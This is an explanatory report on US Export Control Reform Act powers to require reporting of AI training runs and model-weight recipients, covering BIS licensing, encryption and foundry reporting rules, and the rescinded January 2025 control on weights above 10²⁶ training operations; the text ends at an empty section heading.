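# Export Control Reform Act authority over AI model weights and US persons' services

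## The Export Control Reform Act and the rules made under it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA, or the Act) authorizes US controls on dual-use exports, which are goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but can also be used for military purposes, terrorism, law enforcement or weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs those controls. It writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides licence applications and investigates violations. Since October 2022 BIS has used the EAR to keep advanced AI chips from China and some other countries. In January 2025 it added a control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, but it abandoned that control four months later.

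The Act does not require anyone to report AI training runs or the recipients of model weights. BIS could impose such a requirement only if its existing powers allow it, and most of those powers concern things that leave the country or are transferred abroad.

### From emergency powers to a permanent statute

Modern US export controls began in 1940, when Congress let the President restrict exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods once the country was at war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), Congress kept the power in place after 1945 through a series of temporary extensions, at first because heavy foreign demand for American goods was pushing up prices at home. The Export Control Act of 1949 adapted the controls to the Cold War and gave them three stated purposes: the domestic economy,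 foreign policy and national security. Congress loosened the controls in 1969 and again in 1979, after complaints that US firms were losing business to European and Japanese competitors that faced lighter rules.

These laws kept expiring, and Congress did not always renew them in time. When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later Presidents used its successor, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a President regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. IEEPA was the legal basis for dual-use controls from 1994 until 2018, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001.

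The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed the Export Administration Act of 1979 and has no expiry date. It left the existing Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in force until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changes them. Some of the old text survived. In a July 2025 copy of the EAR, BIS still described them as designed primarily to implement the 1979 Act.

Some of the Act's sponsors had AI in mind. Edward Royce, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April 2018 that the bill would close gaps through which "cutting-edge technology like artificial intelligence" could reach Beijing. The Act orders an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that matter to national security, and the candidates BIS put out for comment in November 2018 included AI and machine learning. According to the Congressional Research Service, the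 few controls to emerge by June 2021 included one on software specially designed to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery, but none on AI models in general.

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes two other systems that operate alongside Commerce's controls on dual-use trade. The State Department licenses weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act, and the Treasury runs sanctions under IEEPA. Commercial AI falls mostly under Commerce's controls.

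### The power over items and the power over activities

The Act's core provision, section 4812(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Authority of the President*), states that the President "shall control" the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items" within US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners. The President must also control "the activities of United States persons, wherever located, relating to specific" subjects. There are six, ranging from nuclear explosive devices to "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". The Secretary of Commerce exercises both powers on the President's behalf, and BIS does the daily work.

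The power over items applies only when an item moves. The power over activities does not depend on an item or its movement, so an American engineer who helps a foreign missile programme can come under it even if every part and drawing is foreign. But it covers only a closed list of subjects, which does not include AI. Because both are powers to control, a duty to report would have to be a means of carrying out one of them or rest on the Act's separate provisions about information.

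Much then depends on definitions. The wording below comes from the current U.S. Code's *Definitions*, section 4801; the examples are illustrations.

| Term | Statutory wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | "a commodity, software, or technology" | An AI server, or the program that runs on it |
| Technology | "information, in tangible or intangible form," necessary for "the development, production, or use of an item" | Design files for a chip |
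| Export | "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner; also "the release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States | Uploading a controlled file from Texas to a computer in Ireland; showing controlled source code to a visiting engineer |
| Reexport | Shipment or transmission "from a foreign country to another foreign country"; also release of technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States | Sending the same file on from Ireland to Singapore |
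| In-country transfer | "a change in the end-use or end user of the item" inside one foreign country | An Irish company selling its server to a neighbour |
| United States person | A citizen, national or protected individual, such as a permanent resident or refugee; an entity "organized under the laws of the United States"; and "any person in the United States" | A Delaware company, or a French engineer while she works in Seattle |

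The French engineer is a useful case, because she is a US person and a foreign person at once. Her presence in Seattle makes her a US person, so BIS can restrict her work on the six listed subjects. Her nationality makes her a foreign person, so releasing controlled source code to her counts as an export even though nothing crosses a border. (Lawyers call this a deemed export.)

A transfer can also be an export even if nothing is sold. Section 4812(c) directs the President to apply controls to items "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", and its examples include voluntary decisions and arrangements between parts of one company. A developer that copies a controlled file to its own foreign subsidiary has exported it.

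None of the three movements covers an ordinary transfer between American companies inside the United States. The repealed law's definition, preserved in the U.S. Code (2014), counted some domestic transfers as exports, including those made with the knowledge or intent that the goods would be shipped onward. The 2018 definition has no such provision, but it uses "includes" where the old one used "means", which leaves some room to argue that the list is not exhaustive.

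Congress's policy statement in section 4811 allows export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for military or foreign-policy reasons. Congress also told the government to keep evaluating whether controls damage US technological leadership.

### One shipment of AI servers

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a rack of AI servers to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts the manufacturer needs to establish: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

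The manufacturer first checks whether the EAR apply. Most publicly available software and technology is excluded, which matters a great deal for open-weight models, but the exclusion does not cover hardware.

The manufacturer next classifies the server by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that contained the short-lived control on weights, lists advanced AI chips under 3A090.a and the computers built around them under 4A090.a. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS, which has to answer. A wrong classification does not excuse shipping without a licence. Anything subject to the EAR that matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99.

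The exporter then has to match the ECCN to a destination. An entry usually gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a table called the Country Chart shows which reasons apply to each country. An X in the cell means that the export needs a licence. Some entries bypass the chart and state their destinations directly. For advanced chips, a company's headquarters matters as well as the destination. In 2023 BIS imposed a worldwide licence requirement on transactions for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. If the Malaysian operator is buying for a Chinese parent, the manufacturer therefore needs a licence.

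The manufacturer then checks the end user and end use. It may not deal with someone under a BIS denial order, needs a licence for many dealings with companies on the Entity List (BIS's list of foreign parties it considers a threat), and may not supply a prohibited weapons programme. These restrictions cover everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 products, regardless of ECCN.

Southeast Asian buyers get particular attention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes a March 2026 indictment accusing three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through cut-out companies in the region. The charges are allegations, but they show that a Malaysian address on an invoice may be a poor guide to where a server ends up.

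The fifth fact, what else the customer does, falls under the power to control activities. Financing, contracting or freight forwarding for a weapons-proliferation project can put a customer off limits. The restriction on US persons' support for such projects applies even when the software or technology involved is public and therefore outside the EAR.

If any of these checks means a licence is required, the manufacturer looks for a licence exception, a standing permission to ship on stated terms. Exceptions can overcome many requirements that come from the Control List and the Country Chart, but generally not those that come from the rules on end users and end uses. Since 2024, BIS has also let approved data centres qualify as "validated end users" and receive controlled chips through a streamlined process with security conditions.

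Otherwise the manufacturer applies for a licence. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. It can approve with conditions, such as limits on use or location, and breaking a condition is a violation. The chance of approval also depends on BIS's review policy, which BIS can change. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), BIS moved in January 2026 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some advanced chips, provided the exporter meets certain conditions, including on security.

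According to the Congressional Research Service, 13.7% of US exports by value in 2019 were on the Control List, and only 0.4% needed a licence. The licensing system therefore gives BIS detailed information about a small share of trade and rather little about the rest.

### Knowledge and the "is informed" notice

Exporters seldom have proof of what a customer intends, so many of the end-use rules depend on "knowledge". Under the definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) quoted when it proposed a revision, knowledge of a circumstance includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", and the government may infer that awareness from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. If the manufacturer learns that the Malaysian buyer has no building with enough electricity to run the servers, and ships them without asking why, it may well "know"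 that the servers are going somewhere else. A separate prohibition bars anyone from proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

Several end-use rules in part 744 of the EAR let BIS tell a named company, or the public at large, that a particular transaction needs a licence even though the ordinary rules would require none. Practitioners call this an "is informed" notice. The usual ground is a risk that the item will reach a prohibited use or user. From then on, anyone notified needs the licence, whatever they knew before.

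A notice to one company is fast and can stay out of public view, but it doesn't restrict competitors unless they receive their own. The 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip appears to have been imposed this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes it among the year's achievements in a document that omits it from the list of rules and guidance published in that period. Miller & Chevalier also describe the April 2025 restrictions as applying to certain companies' AI chips.

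The notice imposes a licence requirement, so it gives BIS information only indirectly, when the company describes the transaction in its application. A company that decides not to export does not have to apply, so BIS gets no information from it this way.

### Model weights and training compute

An AI model consists of an architecture, which is the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and a set of weights, which are the numbers used in those operations. Before training, the output is close to meaningless. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the model large amounts of data, measures how good the outputs are and adjusts the weights to improve them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it singled out the weights because architectures and supporting code are often public or open to reverse engineering, while producing a new set of weights takes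 a large cluster of advanced chips. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without repeating the training.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations. For a language model a good approximation is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the parameters are the weights and a token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 comes from the work that each token causes. Passing it forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The January 2025 control on closed weights drew its line at 10²⁶.

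A developer chooses both quantities in advance, so it can estimate the total before the run begins. The owner of the computers can also estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. If 50,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 40% of that in practice, the run in the example would take about 35 days.

The formula is harder to apply to recent systems. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count. Reinforcement learning after the main training run adds operations that the formula misses, because the model first has to generate the text it learns from. A reporting rule with a numerical threshold would have to specify which of these operations to include.

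### What the two reports would be for

A duty to report training runs would require developers to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of any run above a set number of operations. Notice at the start of a run appeals to officials because it would give them weeks or months to arrange testing and security before the finished weights exist. BIS wrote in January 2025 that more capable models would help malicious actors with weapons of mass destruction and cyber operations, and that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year.

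A duty to report recipients would cover who gets a copy of the weights themselves, and where. BIS was worried about theft and diversion. It saw some risk in sending weights to any foreign destination, even to a vetted company in an allied country with strong controls of its own, and thought the risk was probably greatest for the most advanced models. A developer cannot recall a copy after sharing it. BIS could use a register of recipients to see which sites need protection and where to start looking after a leak. A complete register would have to include recipients inside the United States, but a handover between two American companies is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

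## Powers to require reports and records

The Act also lets the Commerce Department demand information, and the main provision granting this power does not mention exports, reexports or transfers. BIS could therefore, in principle, use it on American companies that never send anything abroad. How far the power extends depends on how a court would read the phrase "necessary to carry out this subchapter".

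### What the Act authorizes

Section 4813(a), in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, lists sixteen things the Secretary of Commerce "shall" do. Three of them bear on reporting:

- Paragraph (7): "require measures for compliance with the export controls established under this subchapter".
- Paragraph (8): "require and obtain such information" from US persons and foreign persons "as is necessary to carry out this subchapter".
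- Paragraph (16): "undertake any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law prohibits it.

Paragraphs (7) and (8) had the same wording and numbering in a February 2026 copy of the U.S. Code.

BIS can use paragraph (7) only for something it has restricted. If it restricts a chip, for example, it can require the chip's exporters to screen customers, keep files or send in reports. Paragraph (8) does not depend on a restriction, and it covers people who export nothing. The only test is whether the information is necessary for BIS to carry out the export-control part of the Act. Paragraph (16) also uses the word "necessary", so it is unlikely to authorize a demand that fails under paragraph (8).

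Section 4820(a) gives BIS further powers "in order to enforce" the Act. BIS can "require, inspect, and obtain books, records, and any other information" from anyone "subject to the provisions of this subchapter", and can subpoena "any person" to testify or hand over documents. A breach of a BIS regulation counts as a breach of the Act for these purposes, so BIS can use section 4820 to enforce a reporting duty it validly creates under section 4813. BIS would find it harder to base a new, permanent duty on section 4820 alone, because there has to be some rule to enforce.

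Neither list of powers uses the word "reports". The 1979 law that the Act repealed allowed officials to "require such reports" as well as records (U.S. Code, 2017). A company fighting a reporting rule could point to the change, but probably without much success, because section 4820 itself refers to "reporting requirements". The section requires BIS to keep the cost of reporting down as far as effective enforcement and useful trade statistics allow. It also bars public release of reported information unless the Secretary finds that disclosure is in the national interest, though congressional committees can obtain it.

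### Records, subpoenas and penalties

Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep records of their export transactions, generally for five years. Under BIS's *Producing and inspecting records*, officials may ask anyone in the United States for records "required to be kept by any provision of the EAR", and they encourage voluntary cooperation. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, a federal district court can, after a hearing, order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Claiming the privilege against self-incrimination does not excuse individuals from answering, but it generally prevents the government from using their answers to prosecute them.

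To obtain records, BIS has to know whom to ask. A developer that has never exported anything may hold no records that part 762 covers, and BIS may not know that the developer's training run took place. A reporting duty avoids this problem by requiring the company to come forward.

Section 4819 of the Act makes it unlawful to disregard a reporting or recordkeeping requirement. The civil penalty can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Commerce adjusts the dollar figure for inflation, to $374,474 in 2025. BIS does not have to show intent to impose a civil penalty. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also revoke a violator's licences or bar it from exporting.

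If a developer failed to report a training run, there might be no transaction, and BIS could not then set the fine at twice the transaction's value. The fine would be under $400,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. A ban on exporting would matter more, at least to a developer that runs its models in data centres abroad.

### Reports on exports that need no individual licence

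When a licence exception or general licence removes the need for an application, BIS doesn't receive the details an application would contain. Much of part 743 of the EAR exists to collect some of those details. The table gives the main examples from BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, as the rules stood in March 2026.

| What the report covers | When it is due | What the exporter tells BIS |
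|---|---|---|
| Sensitive dual-use items exported under certain licence exceptions or to validated end users (the Wassenaar reports) | Twice a year | Control number, number of units, destination country |
| High-performance computers sent to a listed group of countries | By the end of the following month | End user's name and address, serial numbers, computing power, licence number |
| More than 100 thermal imaging cameras sent to certain partner countries without an individual licence | Twice a year | Name and address of the consignee or end user, model and serial numbers |
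| Technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest chips, shared under a general licence | Once a year | The technology, everyone in the collaboration, the end product |
| Quantum software and technology released under a general licence to employees from certain countries | Once a year | The technology and the employee's details, as in a licence application |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls and exchange information about their exports. The reports BIS collects for it cover only items on the group's Sensitive List, exclude exports to other members, and don't name the recipient. The first export of a technology to a given recipient counts as one unit, and the exporter reports again only if the type or scope of the technology changes or someone else receives it. BIS could count transfers of model weights the same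 way.

The transistor and quantum rules also require employers to report departures. If an employee from China or another country of concern has had access to the technology under the general licence and then leaves, the employer must tell BIS within 30 days. The employer must also say, if it knows, whether the person is going to a country of concern or only changing employers within the United States.

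BIS can also require reports as a condition of a licence, under section 4813(a)(5). This is why the computer report in the table includes a licence number. Another example is the Encryption Licensing Arrangement, a four-year licence that lets a company sell unlimited quantities of certain encryption products to sensitive foreign government customers. According to BIS's *Encryption items*, the arrangement may require notice before each shipment.

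### Encryption products and published source code

The closest existing parallel to a register of weight recipients is the report on encryption sales, through which BIS collects customers' names. Encryption products are often software, so they are as easy to copy as weights.

Items controlled as encryption items need a licence for every destination except Canada, but Licence Exception ENC lets exporters ship most of them without one. The exception has conditions for more sensitive products, including high-capacity network equipment, non-public encryption source code, and tools for breaking into networks. The exporter must first send BIS a classification request with technical details and, for many sales, wait 30 days. It must then report its sales every six months, by 1 August and 1 February.

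BIS's *Semi-annual sales reports* lists what the reports contain. For a direct sale, the exporter gives the recipient's name and address, the product and the quantity. For a sale through a distributor, the exporter names the distributor, and also the end user if the exporter collected that information during distribution. Copies go to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters.

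BIS can also ask for more technical information at any time. If the company does not answer within 14 days, BIS can suspend or revoke its use of the exception for that product. The threat of losing the exception is probably a better incentive than a fine, since the company would have to go back to applying for licences.

However, exporters do not have to report free and anonymous downloads, most banking uses, or direct exports to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. (The guidance page still lists only Canada.) A US company can also share these products with its foreign subsidiaries and foreign employees for internal use without reporting this. If BIS copied these terms for model weights, it would learn which outside customers held a copy but not which of the developer's own overseas data centres did, although a thief could steal the weights from either. The reports would also be slow,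 since a company that exported on 1 January would have until 1 August to report it.

Published encryption source code, like most public software, is outside the EAR, but it is "subject to the notification requirements". If the code uses non-standard cryptography (broadly, methods that no recognized standards body has adopted or published), the publisher has to email BIS and the Fort Meade coordinator the code's internet address or a copy of the code. The publisher has to send another notice if the address changes, but does not have to report who downloads the code.

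The notice requirement used to apply more widely. In a January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was then called, required publishers to give notice by the time of export to qualify for the lighter treatment of public source code. The rule required nothing of people who later used the code.

Under a similar rule for open-weight models, BIS would learn that a model had been published and where to find it, but it could usually get this information from the news. Notice before publication would be more useful, but the encryption rule does not require it. BIS could impose the encryption notice because it already controlled encryption source code, so it would have to control published weights before requiring a similar notice for them.

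### Chip foundries

The reporting rule most relevant to AI concerns foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090.a if their performance exceeds certain thresholds, but a foundry may not be able to tell whether a chip does. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), customers may misstate what a chip can do, and a contract may stop the foundry from analysing the design file. A company may also have the foundry make a modest-looking chip, then have a second firm package it into something more powerful.

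BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof. It now presumes that any logic chip made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or finer is a 3A090.a chip for data centres when a foundry or packaging company wants to export it. When the rule came out, that meant a licence for every destination in the world. The foundry can escape the presumption in three ways:

1. BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized".
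2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.
3. A packaging company that BIS has approved gives the same assurance.

Foundries report only on the "authorized" designers. To qualify, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a listed group of countries, and no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information for a quarterly report to BIS, which covers the designer's name and contact details, the chips it bought and how many. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about warning signs, such as a civilian company that shares an address with a military facility or a customer that pays well above the market price.

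The reports are meant to cover companies the government knows less about, and only for a limited time. They exclude the 33 designers BIS approved at the outset, including Nvidia and Apple, because the government had already vetted them. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) lets designers rely on authorized status until 31 December 2026 without applying for approval. After that, they must apply, and authorized status lasts only 180 days from the application.

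BIS put the duty on foundries because many companies can design these chips but few can make them. It expected the change to produce 1,704 submissions, some of them between companies, and to take 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes per submission. That looks optimistic for a form that requires a foundry to investigate its customer's ownership, but it suggests that BIS considers the burden small.

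The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before requiring reports. But under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information unless the request displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House. For the foundry rule, BIS added the reports to a collection that already had a number.

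BIS cited section 4812 and all sixteen paragraphs of section 4813(a) as legal authority. It then singled out the powers to list items, prohibit exports, require licences and inform the public, and the residual power in paragraph (16), but not paragraph (8). The 2026 extension repeats the same passage. The rule therefore gives little guidance on what BIS thinks paragraph (8) alone would allow.

### Whether every report depends on a control

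All of these reports concern something BIS already controls, and companies file most of them so that they don't have to apply for a licence. An encryption company tells BIS who its customers are so that it can use the licence exception. A foundry reports on an authorized designer because it would otherwise have to treat the chip as controlled.

When an engineer leaves for another American company, BIS requires the first employer to report the departure if it had released controlled technology to that engineer under a general licence. The duty follows from that release, because the move itself is not an export. An employer that never used the general licence has nothing to report.

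Published encryption source code is a harder case, because it is outside the EAR when the publisher's duty ends. Encryption source code is on the Commerce Control List, and source code for non-standard cryptography leaves the EAR only if the publisher gives notice.

The foundry rule goes further. BIS presumes that the chips meet the 3A090.a thresholds, so it receives data on some that may fall below them. BIS could similarly presume that weights meet a future control if the developer used more than a certain amount of compute, unless the developer proves otherwise. That would bring more models into the reports, but the foundry reports still cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If a foundry in Arizona delivers chips to a designer in California and they stay there, the foundry does not have to report the delivery.

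As an exception to this pattern, the EAR require US persons to report requests to support certain foreign boycotts, such as the Arab League's boycott of Israel, even if they refuse and no sale follows. Congress expressly required those reports in a separate part of the Act, but it did not expressly require reports on AI training. The reports under the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, which a later section covers, are another test of the pattern.

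### Collecting information to decide what to control

BIS has a reasonable argument that the law could allow it to go further than it has in the past. Paragraphs (3) to (5) of section 4813(a) refer to "controlled items", and paragraph (7) refers to controls already "established". Paragraph (8) contains neither limit. Carrying out the subchapter also includes work done before any control exists. BIS has to maintain the control list, and section 4817 creates the process for identifying emerging technologies. Under section 4814, officials advise the President on threats that the Act's authority "may be used to address" and approve the criteria for adding items to the list. They can hardly do this well if they hear only about what BIS has already restricted.

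For example, to judge whether its January 2025 threshold of 10²⁶ operations for model weights was right, BIS would want to know how many models exceed it, who trains them and how quickly training runs are growing. Developers have this information but don't always publish it. "Necessary" can also include what is merely useful or convenient, which is how the Supreme Court read the same word in the Constitution in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819).

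If "necessary" meant only "useful," it would exclude almost nothing, because almost any fact about the technology industry might be useful to someone deciding what to control. BIS could demand the research plans of every software company in the country. In a similar case, *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected part of a telecommunications rule because the regulator had not given the word "necessary" in its statute any real limiting effect.

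Congress has also written a broader power elsewhere. The U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, a provision about the defence industry, covers reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in the President's discretion". Paragraph (8) includes neither "appropriate" nor any reference to discretion. The two provisions come from different laws, which limits the comparison, but a court would probably notice the difference.

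Section 4817 gives some further support to the narrow reading. It lists the sources that should inform the search for emerging technologies: public information, intelligence, the files of the committee that reviews foreign investment, and Commerce's advisory committees. It also requires a period for public comment. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits compulsory reports from industry, which would have been an obvious source to include. When BIS reviewed its chip controls before writing the foundry rule, it relied on similar sources: open-source reporting, public comments, industry analysis and other information the government already had.

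These arguments do not rule out every demand for information about uncontrolled activity. If BIS were drafting a new control on weights and sent a dozen developers a single questionnaire, limited to facts it needed for the draft, the request would fit paragraph (8) fairly well, because BIS could name the task it was carrying out and explain why it needed the answers. A permanent duty to report every large training run, with no control on weights in force or in preparation, would be much harder to defend. If a control did exist, BIS could say that it needed regular reports to keep the threshold up to date, but it would still have to explain why it needed them from a developer whose training run and weights never leave the United States. A later section discusses that problem.

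## Model weights as a controlled item: the January 2025 rule and its rescission

BIS can most easily justify requiring regular reports on items it already restricts. In January 2025 it added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* calls this the first US export control on weights. BIS dropped the entry before any company had to comply, but the text still shows how the agency would define a covered model, measure its training compute and decide who may hold a copy.

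### Whether weights are an item

The Act's power over items covers model weights only if they are a commodity, software or technology. A file of numbers is not a commodity in any ordinary sense, so weights have to be software or technology to be covered.

The EAR define software as one or more programs in a fixed form, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A weights file contains numbers, not instructions. Another program loads the numbers and multiplies by them. But that program produces nothing useful without the weights, which determine its output much as code does in ordinary software.

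Model weights are arguably "technology" under the EAR, which defines the term to include information necessary to use an item. If the model as a whole is software, it is an item, and nobody can use it without its weights. The EAR's examples of technology, which include formulae and tables, also support this reading. But "technology" usually means knowledge about how to make or operate something, and no one learns how to build a model by reading 400 billion numbers. In that respect, the weights are closer to a finished machine than to the blueprint an engineer reads to learn how to build it.

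The January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified model weights as technology, not software. Their Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) began with 4E, in which 4 is the category for computers and E means technology. Software has the letter D. Yet BIS also described AI models as "software programs" in the rule's explanatory preamble, and gave no reason for treating the weights differently from the program that uses them.

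Whether weights are classified as technology or software matters because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, but not software in machine-readable form. If weights were software, they would look more like machine-readable code than source code, and BIS would have a weaker basis for controlling access by foreign staff at American laboratories.

The argument that weights are only data, and not software or technology, would probably fail in court, because the Act defines technology broadly and weights are necessary to use the model. BIS never enforced the control, so no court had to decide the question.

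### Published weights

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting a file on a public website is enough. Published material is not subject to the EAR, so a developer that releases its weights for anyone to download needs no licence, and neither does anyone who later sends them abroad.

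The exclusion applies more clearly to some open-weight models than to others. Developers often release weights under terms that limit commercial use or bind anyone who passes on a copy. A strict reader could call such terms restrictions on dissemination. The January 2025 rule avoided the problem by treating "closed-weight" and "not published" as the same thing, which suggests that BIS did not intend to examine the detailed terms of open licences.

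BIS also kept its options open. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now", and that it was not "today" imposing controls on them. It gave several reasons:

- Small research groups and companies rely on open models, including for work on safety and cyber defence.
- Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's risks for themselves.
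- The best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and BIS knew of none trained on more than 10²⁶ operations.

All of these are policy reasons, and the last could change with a single release. The exclusion is in BIS's own regulations, so BIS could narrow it, as it did in section 734.7 for some encryption software and for certain files posted online for making gun frames and receivers. A similar carve-out for weights would face free-speech objections, which a later section covers.

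### The emerging-technology route

BIS could also have used the section 4817 process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies. That process requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would keep it from spreading.

Once the process identifies a technology, Commerce must control its export. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. It can act quickly with interim controls, such as an "is informed" notice. Controls under this section also affect investment, because the technology becomes a "critical technology" for the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

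Weights would be a natural candidate for control under section 4817, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not cite that section as legal authority for 4E091. It relied on the general power over items in section 4812 and the list of powers in section 4813(a). It also used the Act's exemption from the normal rulemaking procedure to issue the rule before taking comments. Section 4817 would have required it to seek comments before it finished identifying the technology, so the general powers were faster. Nothing in the Act makes section 4817 the only way to control a new technology.

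### Counting to 10²⁶

Entry 4E091 covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Parameters meant any values learned in training. Operations meant the arithmetic used in the main training run and any later training, but not in collecting and selecting the data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose compute as its measure of capability because compute tends to rise with performance. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already in use around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Officials expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS said it would consider better measures if any appeared.

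The entry included a worked calculation for a very simple network, and the result was the formula given earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it gives:

- 40 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the line.
- 45 trillion tokens: 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations, over it.

The model crosses the threshold at about 41.7 trillion tokens. Later training also counts, so a developer that stops at 40 trillion has only 4 × 10²⁴ operations left, about 4% of what it has already used, and a modest round of fine-tuning would bring the model under the control.

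BIS also addressed models trained on another model's output. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data toward the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent training that other model as well.

Suppose a company trained a small model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of which used text written by its own closed model, which had taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Neither model reaches the 10²⁶ threshold alone. The rule would have added the two totals, so the small model would have counted as at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and its weights would have needed a licence, although the larger model's would not. BIS presumably wanted to stop developers from copying a powerful model's abilities into one that stayed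 below the threshold. If several closed models supplied the data, the developer added the training of only the largest, and never had to count the same operation twice.

This provision partly settles how to count the computing used in reinforcement learning. The rule treated different versions of a model as one model for this purpose. If text the model itself had generated accounted for more than 10% of the training operations, the operations used to generate that text apparently counted too. A developer would need much better records for this test than for the basic formula, because the developer would have to know where the training data came from and how much computing each source had used.

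### Open models and the moving floor

Published weights were outside the control regardless of size. Weights derived from a published model were also outside it, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations "defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation is binding.) The reference to Note 2 is ambiguous because the entry has two notes with that number, one defining operations in general and the other dealing with the strongest open model. The two readings should give similar answers for a company adapting the strongest open model.

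For example, a company might take an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, add 2 × 10²⁵ of its own and keep the result private. The total is over 10²⁶, but the new weights are not controlled because the company added less than the allowance. If it added 3 × 10²⁵, it would need a licence to export them.

The note on the strongest open model excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match that open model on a range of common benchmarks using the most efficient published methods. The effective threshold was therefore the higher of 10²⁶ operations and that number. The exclusion made no difference in January 2025. But if an open model later appeared that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence.

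The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. The exclusion applied to American and foreign releases alike, so a Chinese company could have raised the threshold for American controls by publishing a strong enough model. This was consistent with the bureau's reasoning, because controls on weaker American models would then have hurt their developers and protected very little.

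Exporters could decide for themselves whether a model was below the threshold, using guidance on BIS's website or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS to classify the model, which would have given BIS details about the training run. But such requests were voluntary, and a developer confident in its own classification had little reason to make one.

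A reporting rule would need to treat the floor differently. It makes sense to stop requiring a license for a model that is no better than a freely available one, but officials who want to know how quickly developers are scaling up would still want reports on it. If BIS reused the definition in 4E091 for reporting, the reports would cover less of the industry each time a stronger open model came out.

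### Who needed a licence

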